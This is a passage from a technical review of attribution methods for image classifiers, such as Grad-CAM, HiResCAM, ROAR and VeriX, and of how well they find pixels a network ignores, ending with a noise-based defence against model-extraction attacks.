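A coarse grid affects small or thin objects most. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which Grad-CAM failed to highlight some bicycles, and suggest that a 14 by 14 map may be too coarse for such thin shapes. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that grid size matters. The original GoogLeNet, with a 7 by 7 grid, classified images better than their modified version with a 14 by 14 grid, but was worse at locating objects (49.3% localization error against 43.0%). Earlier layers have finer grids, but Grad-CAM locates objects less accurately the earlier the layer, because those layers respond to local details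 and not to whole objects.

Each cell also depends on pixels outside the block beneath it, although enlarging the map gives the opposite impression. Every convolution and pooling step widens the area that feeds into a cell. In VGG-16, one value in the last feature maps depends on a patch of the image 196 pixels wide, which is most of the picture. A pixel under a cell with a score of zero may therefore contribute to a high score several cells away.

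### Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" lies on the cat, but it is too coarse to show that the stripes matter. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map for the same class:

$$G^c = B^c \odot \mathrm{enlarge}(L^c)$$

Here B^c is the Guided Backpropagation map and ⊙ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. The result is called Guided Grad-CAM. In a test, 43 online workers saw maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object and were asked which kind each map depicted. They answered correctly for 61% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps and 44% of the Guided Backpropagation maps, so the Grad-CAM factor adds information about the class.

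The product is high only where the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM values are both high. A smooth patch of the elephant's side may score low because it has no edges for Guided Backpropagation to pick up, even if its Grad-CAM value is high. Sharp blades of grass may score low because of any of the three kinds of zero in the Grad-CAM map.

Multiplying the two maps also makes low scores much more common. A pixel with 0.5 in both maps gets 0.25 in the product. If scores in the two maps were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quarter of the pixels in each map would fall below 0.25, but about 60% would in the product. A defender who applies the same threshold to the product would select many more pixels, with no additional evidence that the classifier ignores them. Since Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights,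 the fine detail that separates high scores from low ones within a Grad-CAM region may come mostly from the photograph.

### HiResCAM and the case against averaging

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to the averaging step in Grad-CAM. A network may use the same feature differently in different places, and a single weight per feature map hides this. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

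$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In a simple example, one feature map has two positions, with values 4 and 2, and feeds a single fully connected layer. The gradient at each position is then the layer's weight for that position, and HiResCAM gives exactly what the position adds to the class score. The table compares these contributions with Grad-CAM's values before the ReLU.

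| Weights at the two positions | HiResCAM | Averaged weight | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 12 and 6 | 3 | 12 and 6 |
| 3 and 0 | 12 and 0 | 1.5 | 6 and 3 |
| 3 and −3 | 12 and −6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The methods agree when the weights are equal. The weights are always equal in networks with CAM's architecture, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, so the criticism does not apply to them. With weights of 3 and 0, Grad-CAM highlights a position that adds nothing to the score. With weights of 3 and −3, it gives zero to both positions, although one of them raises the score by 12. This last error is the most dangerous for a defender, who would conclude that both positions are unimportant.

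Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM, when applied at the last convolutional layer, correctly identifies the positions that raise the class score in any CNN that ends in one fully connected layer. They do not claim this for other networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG19, which each end in three fully connected layers. The positions in the proof are also cells in the last feature maps, each of which depends on a wide patch of pixels.

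The HiResCAM paper measures how much the methods differ in practice on a ResNet and a DenseNet, each modified to end in one fully connected layer without the pooling step. The average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the correct one ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero, because the proof makes its map the correct one. Online workers also compared 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, they more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object.

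Grad-CAM also matched the outlines of objects slightly better overall. Draelos and Carin argue that this should not count in its favour as an explanation, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct map would then highlight the tracks. If the network does rely on the tracks, a map that covers only the train would lead a defender to think the tracks could be changed without affecting the classification. In medical imaging, *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) warns that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights irrelevant locations. In examples from Draelos and Carin, it highlighted the heart and the body wall for abnormalities that the network had found in the lungs.

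Stronger evidence comes from a network that provably cannot use part of the image. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built one from VGG16 by removing its last pooling layer and permanently setting to zero the weights that connected the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps to the rest of the network. The top five rows still depend on pixels well below them, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, had no effect on the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% with no weights set to zero.

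They then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal at the top and another of the same kind in the unused strip. The part of the Grad-CAM map inside the strip came to about 22% of the whole map, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared values. For HiResCAM, the figure was zero. They also proved that, for a simpler network with one linear layer and random weights, Grad-CAM gives positive scores on average to an unused region that contains some activity, as long as the network has more than 20 filters.

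A defender needs low scores to be correct, and HiResCAM does less well by that measure than on the evidence above, where it looks clearly better. It gave zero to 61% of the image because it blanked everything under the nine disconnected rows. The network could not use 24% of the image, so 37% of the image scored zero even though changing it could affect the output. This mistake would make a defender change pixels that the classifier may be using, whereas Grad-CAM's mistake in this experiment would make a defender overlook some pixels that are safe to change.

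### Noisy gradients and finer maps

Jalwana and colleagues agree that a single weight per feature map discards useful detail, but they warn against simply using the separate gradients, as HiResCAM does. Gradients are very sensitive to small changes, so one position may get an exaggerated score, and averaging suppresses this noise. The objection is weak for a network that ends in one fully connected layer, because its gradients there are fixed weights. It matters for networks like VGG-16, for which HiResCAM also has no guarantee.

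Their own method, CAMERAS, averages over several sizes of the image instead of over positions. It enlarges the photograph in steps, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and runs the network on each copy. Larger copies produce finer grids, up to roughly 31 by 31 instead of 7 by 7 in ResNet. CAMERAS skips any copy that gets a different label. It enlarges the feature maps and gradients from the remaining copies to the size of the original image and averages them. It then multiplies the averaged gradients by the averaged feature maps, adds up the results and applies a ReLU.

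Jalwana and colleagues report up to 27.5% fewer errors than earlier methods in the pointing game, which tests whether the highest point of a map falls on the right object. Their maps also changed when they randomised the network's weights. Neither result is much evidence about the low scores, since the pointing game uses only the highest value. Enlarging a photograph also adds no information to it, and the final ReLU leaves the three kinds of zero in place.

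Other variants don't use gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score to set that map's weight, while Ablation-CAM sets each feature map to zero and measures how far the score falls. Both are slow because they run the network once for every feature map, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the field, identifies this slowness as the main limit on their use. Both still give each feature map a single weight. In the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, about a fifth of the two methods' maps, by the same measure, lay in the strip the network could not use.

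*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) identifies the difference between sensitivity and sufficiency as a limit of gradient and activation maps. A finer grid does not remove this difference.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer doesn't have the convolutional feature maps that Grad-CAM needs. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. The widely used ViT-B/16 model has patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels again gives a grid of 14 by 14. The network also adds a class token, which does not belong to any patch. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token using information from the others. After the last layer, a standard vision transformer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

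To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, researchers usually drop the class token, arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat each token dimension as a feature map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of explanations for breast scans, describes this adaptation and newer methods that combine attention with gradients. The grid may be misleading, though, because after several layers of attention each patch's token also contains information from other patches.

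*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a related method on vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for CNNs, and just 26 either justified their adaptation or cited earlier work as its basis. The choice of adaptation makes a large difference to the map. Someone using ViT-B/16 has to pick a layer, a point within that layer and a way to compute the weights, which gives well over 100 plausible maps for one image and one class. For a photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, and others looked almost like the reverse.

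Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank. After the final attention step, the patch tokens no longer influence the class token, so the gradient of the class score with respect to them is zero. This is another source of zeros, unrelated to the content of the image. Nearly every pixel in such a map could appear unimportant to a defender, including those that show the dog.

Taking the tokens from just before the last attention step avoids this problem, because they can still affect the class token. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) did this with Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on the transformer DINOv2, and compared the maps with the outlines of lesions in 49 correctly classified eye images. This comparison measures whether the maps cover the lesions, but it cannot establish that the classifier used the lesions, as Draelos and Carin argued about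 object outlines. Their proof for HiResCAM cannot establish it either, because it covers only CNNs.

In 23 of the 175 papers, the map was used within a larger system, for example to choose which patches to mask. Wall and colleagues ask for especially clear reporting in such cases, because an unstated choice can change the system's results as well as a picture in a paper. Using a map to choose which pixels to alter for security is a similar case. Two defenders could both report applying Grad-CAM to ViT-B/16 and still alter different parts of the same photograph.

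## Choosing the ignored pixels and testing the choice

An attribution map only ranks pixels, so a defender has to choose a cutoff, what to replace the pixels below it with, and how to check that the classifier still gives the same answer. Each choice affects which pixels count as ignored. Running the classifier once on the altered image tests only one change, while a mathematical proof covers every change up to a given size but needs far more computation.

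### From a map to a set of pixels

The defender ranks the pixels by score, picks a threshold, and records the pixels below it in a mask m, which holds 1 for every pixel to change and 0 for every pixel to keep. If x is the photograph and a is a replacement image of the same size, the altered photograph is

$$x' = (1 - m)\odot x + m \odot a$$

The replacement might be flat grey, a blurred copy of the photograph, or the photograph with noise added. The defender then runs the classifier on x′ and compares its output with the output for x. If the two agree by the defender's chosen standard, the mask marks an ignorable set for that replacement.

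Guiga and Roscoe set their threshold as a fraction of the map's highest value, so a single pixel's score determines how many others fall below it. For example, if five pixels have scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a threshold at 0.4 of the maximum selects the lowest three. If noise in the gradient doubles the top score to 2.0, the threshold rises to 0.8 and selects the lowest four, although their scores haven't changed. A percentile threshold avoids this problem. The 30th percentile, which Simonyan and colleagues used for their background pixels, always selects about 15,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. But it selects that many even when the classifier uses nearly the whole photograph.

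Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores puts those with scores near zero at the bottom. A signed ranking instead puts the pixels with the most negative scores there, and these may be among the most influential in the image.

What replaces the removed pixels can affect the result as much as the threshold does. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) point out in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* that every way of removing evidence also adds some. Painting a region green may suggest grass, which makes "giraffe" more likely. Blurring adds less evidence but removes little from an image that is already smooth, such as a seashore. The outline of the mask also adds evidence. They show a mask that changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, yet the classifier no longer labels it a tabby cat, so the mask works as an adversarial example.

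To fix this, they varied the replacement at random while training a network to produce masks. Half the time they used a strongly blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise a random colour with noise. A defender can likewise test a set of pixels with several replacements. This also catches cases where the classifier's answer stays the same only because the picture has hardly changed, such as when a patch of sky is already close to the grey that replaces it.

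With random noise, the defender also has to decide how many draws to test. Suppose the label stays the same in 100 independent draws, as it did for the elephant in Guiga and Roscoe's experiment. If the noise changed the label 3% of the time, the probability of 100 unchanged labels in a row would be about 5%. The defender can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3% for that photograph, that set of pixels and that noise.

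### Ignorable separately and ignorable together

The two-pixel example of saturation from the first section also shows how the size of a change affects the answer. The output is

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

and the image is (1, 1), where both gradients are zero. Setting either pixel to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

More generally, y stays at 1 as long as x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. If the defender lowers pixel values by at most 0.5, both pixels can change at once. If the change may be as large as 1, only one can change, but it can be either. If it may be larger than 1, neither can change safely. The number of pixels that can be ignored thus depends on the size of the change, even for the same image and network. Cloak, a method for withholding private data, deals with this by learning a separate noise scale for each pixel.

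The right choice is to remove one of the two pixels, but thresholding a map cannot select just one. The gradient scores both pixels 0, so any positive threshold selects both, and removing both destroys the output. Integrated Gradients scores both 0.5, so a threshold selects both or neither. Any map that gives equal scores to pixels the formula treats alike has the same problem.

Conversely, changing a whole set of pixels can leave the output the same even when changing only part of the set would alter it. Suppose the output is y = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|, which a network can compute with two ReLUs, and the input is again (1, 1). Setting both pixels to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting only one of them to 0 lowers y to 0. A defender who has tested a large set therefore cannot assume that part of it is safe to change, and needs to test the exact set they intend to change.

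### Deletion and insertion curves

To test a map's whole ranking of pixels instead of a single set, researchers remove or restore pixels in steps and plot the class probability after each step. For a deletion curve, they remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and the probability should fall quickly if the map is good. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image. Researchers restore the highest-ranked pixels first, and a good map should produce a quick rise in probability. The area under each curve summarises it in one number.

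The insertion curve is more useful for a defender. Restoring the top 30% of pixels to a grey image produces the same picture as painting the bottom 70% grey in the original, so an insertion curve read from right to left shows how the output changes as someone removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. In the saturation example, the output goes from 0 to 1 when the first pixel returns and stays there when the second does. Removing the lower-ranked pixel from the original therefore leaves the output at 1, and removing both drops it to 0.

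A map can do well on one of the two curves and badly on the other, because the curves test for different regions. Dabkowski and Gal describe these as the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In their photograph of several seals, part of one seal's face was enough for a confidence above 90%, but preventing the classification meant removing all the seals. A high deletion score therefore does not guarantee that the classifier can do without the pixels the map ranks lowest.

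Both curves can also mislead because a network trained on ordinary photographs was not trained on images with half their pixels painted grey. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) notes that the network's output may change because the picture is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing pixels mattered.

### Removing pixels and retraining

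In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to remove this confusion by training new networks on the altered pictures, a test they named ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed a map for every training and test image with a trained ResNet-50, then replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour. They trained five new networks from scratch on each altered dataset and averaged their accuracy on the altered test images. A ranking does well if accuracy falls sharply. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes).

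A small artificial dataset shows why they thought retraining was necessary. Only four of its 16 features carried information about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

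The same gap appeared in real photographs. ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on unaltered ImageNet images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information about the label, but the original network could not use it.

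They also ran the reverse test, "keep and retrain", in which they kept the highest-ranked pixels and replaced the rest. This is closer to what a defender does. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet when only a tenth of the pixels were kept.

| Ranking | Highest tenth kept | Lowest tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
| Edge detector | 65.79% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% |
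| Integrated Gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 71.03% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25% | 11.09% |

Classifiers reached almost the same accuracy with the pixels Guided Backpropagation ranked lowest as with those it ranked highest. This is partly because the rankings are signed, so the lowest tenth includes the pixels with the largest negative scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which ranks pixels by absolute value, all three basic methods did slightly better than random at choosing pixels to remove. Guided Backpropagation improved by about 8 percentage points at the 90% removal level. A defender who takes the lowest-ranked pixels from a signed map may therefore be picking some of its most informative ones.

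SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of many noisy gradient maps. The tenth of pixels it ranked lowest held little information about the label, as a defender would want, but the tenth it ranked highest was no better than a random tenth. The method seems to find whole objects, including their redundant parts, so it is much better at finding the pixels whose removal destroys the label than at finding a small set that preserves it.

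The choice of method made little difference at the number of pixels a defender might realistically change. Replacing the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels gave an accuracy of 73.96% with SmoothGrad-Squared, 72.69% with a random ranking and 71.56% with Guided Backpropagation. Hooker and colleagues consider "keep and retrain" a weak way to tell methods apart.

### What ROAR measures

An obvious objection to ROAR is that it scores a different network from the one that produced the map. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that results from a series of retrained networks indicate how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, but reveal less about a particular model. Hooker and colleagues accept that the networks differ, but reply that if accuracy falls more than it does for a random ranking, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either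 the pixels were not useful to the network or other pixels carry the same information. They expect tests at a range of removal levels to reveal this redundancy, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is removed.

That reply is reasonable for comparing methods, but it is little help to a defender, who will usually keep using the original network. In an extreme case, removing a random 90% of pixels lowers accuracy by 13 percentage points if the network is retrained, but eliminates nearly all of its accuracy if it isn't. ROAR is directly relevant only if the defender plans to retrain the classifier on altered images.

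ROAR also gives better scores to certain shapes of mask. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reports that on CIFAR-10, when Guided Backpropagation or Integrated Gradients chose the pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% were gone, while Grad-CAM did much better. The paper attributes Grad-CAM's slight lead over the paper's method to the smoothness of Grad-CAM's maps, and reports that smoothing the method's maps closed the gap.

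Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this by blurring finished maps and running ROAR again. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, because the blurring program doesn't use the network. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different smoothing method improved it in 74. With ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's known faults, the counts were 78 and 76.

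In their simplest experiment, they used no map and removed either half the pixels at random or a randomly placed rectangle of the same area from images in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with the scattered pixels removed and 28% with the rectangle removed. A network can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not the middle of a large gap. Coarse maps such as Grad-CAM produce connected regions, which gives them an advantage unrelated to what the original network uses.

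The result also suggests that, for a fixed number of pixels, defenders who want to keep as much information in the image as possible will usually lose less by changing a scattered set than a solid block. The existing classifier may not cope better with the scattered set, though, because scattered changes add many sharp edges that it may never have seen in training.

### What attribution scores cannot establish

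These tests all judge a map by altering images. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for one widely used group of methods, a defender cannot in general skip such tests and trust a score of zero.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its average output on a baseline:

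$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

Here φ_j is the score of feature j and μ is the baseline, which may be a single black image or a set of images. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

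A single-pixel example shows what goes wrong. Let the pixel's value be v = 1 and its baseline 0. Because the pixel is the only feature, any method that satisfies completeness must give it the score f(1) − f(0). The table compares two functions that a small ReLU network can compute.

| Function | Score at v = 1 | Effect of lowering v from 1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| \|2v − 1\| | 0 | Output falls by 0.2 |
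| min(1, 2v) | 1 | None |

Changing the pixel with a score of zero affects the output immediately, while the pixel with a score of 1 can fall to a value of 0.5 before the output changes. The score depends on how the function differs between the baseline and the image, but the defender wants to know how the function behaves near the image.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch is always possible, because for any behaviour near the image and any score for the feature, some model in the class has both. They also show that no rule for deciding from the scores whether a model depends on a feature is guaranteed to detect dependence more often than it raises a false alarm, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin. They extend the result from single features to groups.

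The theorem requires two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as a black image usually does. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary ReLU networks are. Linear models don't meet this second condition, and these methods give correct answers for them.

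The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which fails completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient always settles the question for sufficiently small changes. The theorem also does not address Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation. It concerns the worst model in a class, and the network a defender has trained may behave far better.

They therefore also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tested whether the attribution scores identified the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad all performed close to random guessing, although the last two had sometimes done well on tabular data with few features. These results are limited evidence about ignorable sets, because each test sampled only ten pixels per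 image and changed them one at a time, while a defender changes thousands and can tolerate some mistakes among them.

A later preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), claims that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so the claim would apply to images if it holds.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model itself many times instead. In their example, a watermark occupies ten pixels and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 queries are then enough to detect, with a probability above 90% and no false alarms, whether changing those pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. But the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this guarantee is infeasible for a set of 1,000. Practical methods must either give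 a weaker guarantee or use the structure of the network.

### Searching for a sufficient subset

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, also query the network directly, but they use one fixed replacement, the average colour. They look for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the probability of the predicted class above a chosen threshold when all other pixels take that colour. Those other pixels form an ignorable set for that replacement.

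Their algorithm, backward selection, starts with the whole image. It tries masking each pixel in turn and permanently masks the one whose masking lowers the confidence least. It repeats this until every pixel is masked. The later a pixel is masked, the higher it ranks. The algorithm then restores pixels from the top of the ranking until the confidence reaches the threshold again.

In the saturation example, backward selection would mask either pixel and keep the other, because masking both lowers the output to 0. No threshold could produce this result. Backward selection can because it evaluates every pixel again after each removal, whereas a map scores them all once, on the intact image.

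The number of network runs in a full search rises with the square of the number of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so a full search takes about 525,000 runs, which Carter and colleagues completed in 30 to 60 seconds. An ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels would need about 4 billion. For ImageNet images, they instead used the gradient to choose 100 pixels to mask at a time. One gradient computation per round replaces the separate trials, and a batch of 32 images took one to two minutes on ten graphics processors. The subsets are still sufficient, because the algorithm checks each one on the network, but they may be larger than necessary.

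On CIFAR-10, the resulting sets averaged less than 5% of an image, which was enough for the three networks to classify it with at least 99% confidence. When Carter and colleagues kept exactly 5% of each test image, or about 51 pixels, a ResNet18 classified 94.8% of the images correctly, compared with 95.2% for whole images, and its average confidence rose slightly. With a random 5% of the pixels, accuracy was 10%, which is chance for ten categories, so the result depends on which pixels are kept.

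Four participants classified the 5% subsets with an average accuracy of only 19%. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed about 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and the pixels often lay outside the object. They traced the plate and the table in an image of a pizza, and were in the sky in an image of a traffic light. A defender who altered the sky because it seemed irrelevant would have removed the pixels that the network was using.

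Backward selection finds one ignorable set among many. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom border of the image because of how the program broke ties between pixels whose removal had equal effects. When Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, the subsets shifted towards the centre. The network had not changed, so the border had no special importance for its classifications.

### Ignorable sets belong to one network

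Carter and colleagues then gave the ResNet18's 5% subsets to other networks and found that these networks needed pixels the ResNet18 could ignore. The ResNet18 that had selected the subsets classified 94.8% of the images correctly from them. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, classified 25.8% correctly. A ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%.

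Which pixels can be ignored therefore depends on both the network and the image. A defender who updates the classifier has to choose the pixels again, even if the design and the training data stay the same. However, the experiment masks nearly the whole image, and networks may agree much more about a smaller set, such as the least important tenth of the pixels.

New networks trained on the subsets, however, reached between 92% and 95% accuracy on the subsets of test images, even when a network of another design had chosen the pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, not quirks of one network. On this view, the second ResNet18 failed because it had learned to use other patterns.

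The high accuracy after retraining may also arise partly because the positions of the chosen pixels reveal the first network's prediction, since backward selection keeps whatever supports that prediction. A ResNet20 trained on whole images had an accuracy of 92.5%, but one trained on the subsets chosen by a ResNet18 reached 94.9%, almost exactly the accuracy of the ResNet18 itself. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that found information leaking through the shape of a mask in a similar way. If this explanation is right, the poor transfer to existing networks is the more relevant result for a defender.

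A defender might use the size of the subset to estimate how much room there is for changes, but studies disagree about when subsets are large. Carter and colleagues found larger subsets for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones at every confidence level they tested, while Kelly and colleagues found the opposite with other networks. Averaging the outputs of several networks also made the subsets larger, because the combined classifier used the evidence each network relied on. An owner who combines networks to improve accuracy will therefore probably have fewer ignored pixels to change.

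### Sets with a proof

Backward selection establishes that a set of pixels is ignorable for one replacement. A verified explanation extends this to every change up to a given size. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, divide the pixels of an image x into an explanation A, which stays fixed, and an irrelevant set B, which may vary. For a classifier, the guarantee is that

$$\text{if } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i \in B, \text{ and } x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \in A, \text{ then } f(x') = f(x)$$

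where f(x) is the predicted label. This covers infinitely many images, including the ones an attacker would choose. If an irrelevant set can vary safely in this sense, every part of it can too. That does not hold for a set tested with one replacement, as the example of y = 1 − |x₁ − x₂| showed.

VeriX builds the set by going through the pixels one at a time with a solver, a program that either proves a statement about the network or finds a counterexample. For each pixel, the solver checks whether the label can change if that pixel and all the pixels already in B vary by up to ε. If the solver proves that the label cannot change, the pixel joins B. Otherwise the pixel joins A, and any counterexample the solver has found is an image with a different label.

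In the saturation example, suppose that any change in the output counts as a change of prediction. With ε = 1, VeriX tests x₁ first, and the solver proves that the output stays at 1 for every value of x₁ from 0 to 2, so x₁ joins B. When x₂ may vary too, the solver finds the counterexample (0, 0), so x₂ joins A. If VeriX had started with x₂, then x₂ would have joined B and x₁ would have joined A. With ε = 0.5, both pixels join B. The guarantee is the same for every order, but a different order might produce a larger B, because VeriX ensures only that no further pixel can join the set it has built.

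The explanation for a handwritten "2" from MNIST contained white pixels from the digit and, less intuitively, black pixels from the empty background. If background pixels at the left or in the middle turned white, the network might read the digit as a "0" or a "3", so it depends on their being black. But Integrated Gradients with a black baseline scores all of these background pixels exactly zero.

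The drawback is the amount of computation. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and nine rival labels, so if the solver has to rule out each rival separately for each pixel, one image can take up to 7,056 solver runs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with 1,000 possible labels could take about 50 million, and each run would have to analyze a much larger network.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, a successor that reduced computing time. VeriX+ first computes how far the predicted class's score could fall if each pixel varied alone by up to ε, then starts with the pixels that could lower it least. This ranking serves as an attribution map that accounts for the size of the planned change. VeriX+ also checks pixels in batches and splits a batch only if the check fails. This takes two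 checks if every pixel is irrelevant, but almost twice as many checks as there are pixels if none is. VeriX+ also tests the likeliest rival labels first, because after one failure it can skip the rest.

These changes made explanations 38% smaller on a dataset of traffic signs and cut computing time by 90% on MNIST. A smaller explanation leaves more pixels in the irrelevant set for the defender to use. If the solver stops without an answer for a pixel, VeriX+ keeps that pixel in the explanation. The guarantee therefore holds even with a weak solver, but the irrelevant set may be much smaller than it could be.

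Handwritten digits and traffic signs are small pictures compared with the photographs of an elephant and a coffee mug that Guiga and Roscoe used. The size of their changes is also an obstacle, since nearly all of their noise fell between 50 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. A proof for such changes would need an ε of about 200, which allows a pixel to take most of its possible values. Raising ε can only make the guarantee harder to meet, so many pixels that VeriX could certify as irrelevant for slight changes may not qualify for changes this large.

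## Adding noise to low-attribution pixels to hide a network's weights

In 2020, Guiga and Roscoe proposed a defence that adds random noise to the low-attribution pixels of every image a user submits, then returns the classifier's answer for the noisy image. An honest user should still get the right label, but an attacker trying to work out the weights from the answers gets slightly wrong numbers. In their main test, the defence cut the agreement between the attacker's copy and the original network from 77% to 34%. However, the chosen pixels were probably not the ones the classifier ignores, and a much stronger attack was available.

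### Extraction by solving equations

The defence is a response to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, who treated each answer from a model as an equation in which the weights are the unknowns. The simplest case is logistic regression, a model with two classes that turns a weighted sum of d input values into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + \beta)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w\cdot x + \beta$$

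The attacker chose x and can see P, so only the d weights w and the bias β are unknown. The equation on the right is linear, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on Amazon's prediction service as a stand-in for a victim's model, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy gave the same answers as the original on every input they tested.

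For models with more classes or a hidden layer, they trained a copy until its probabilities matched the recorded ones. A softmax regression with 530 unknown parameters took 530 queries to copy perfectly. For a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters, 4,450 queries produced a copy that matched the original on 99.89% of test inputs. The queries were random, and the attacker could send them all in one batch. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, classes these as equation-solving attacks and notes that the attacker needs to know the model's architecture.

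An attacker may want a copy of a network to avoid paying for each query, or to search it for inputs that get past a spam filter. A copy can also expose training data. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face recognition model and used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training set, with about 20 times fewer queries than they would have needed using the original. A service can make extraction harder by returning only labels, but this doesn't prevent it. Their label-only attacks produced copies that matched the target on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

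Guiga and Roscoe applied the attack to LeNet, an early CNN, trained on CIFAR-10. Extracting all 62,006 of LeNet's parameters was impractical, so they assumed that the attacker already knew everything except the last fully connected layer, which has 850 parameters (84 weights and one bias for each of the ten classes). This assumption favours the attacker, so a defence that works here should also work against someone who knows less.

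### The defence step by step

When a query image x arrives, the service does the following:

1. It computes a Guided Grad-CAM map and finds the map's highest value m.
2. It selects every pixel whose value p in the map satisfies 0 ≤ p < t × m, where t is a fixed threshold.
3. It adds a fresh random number to each selected pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
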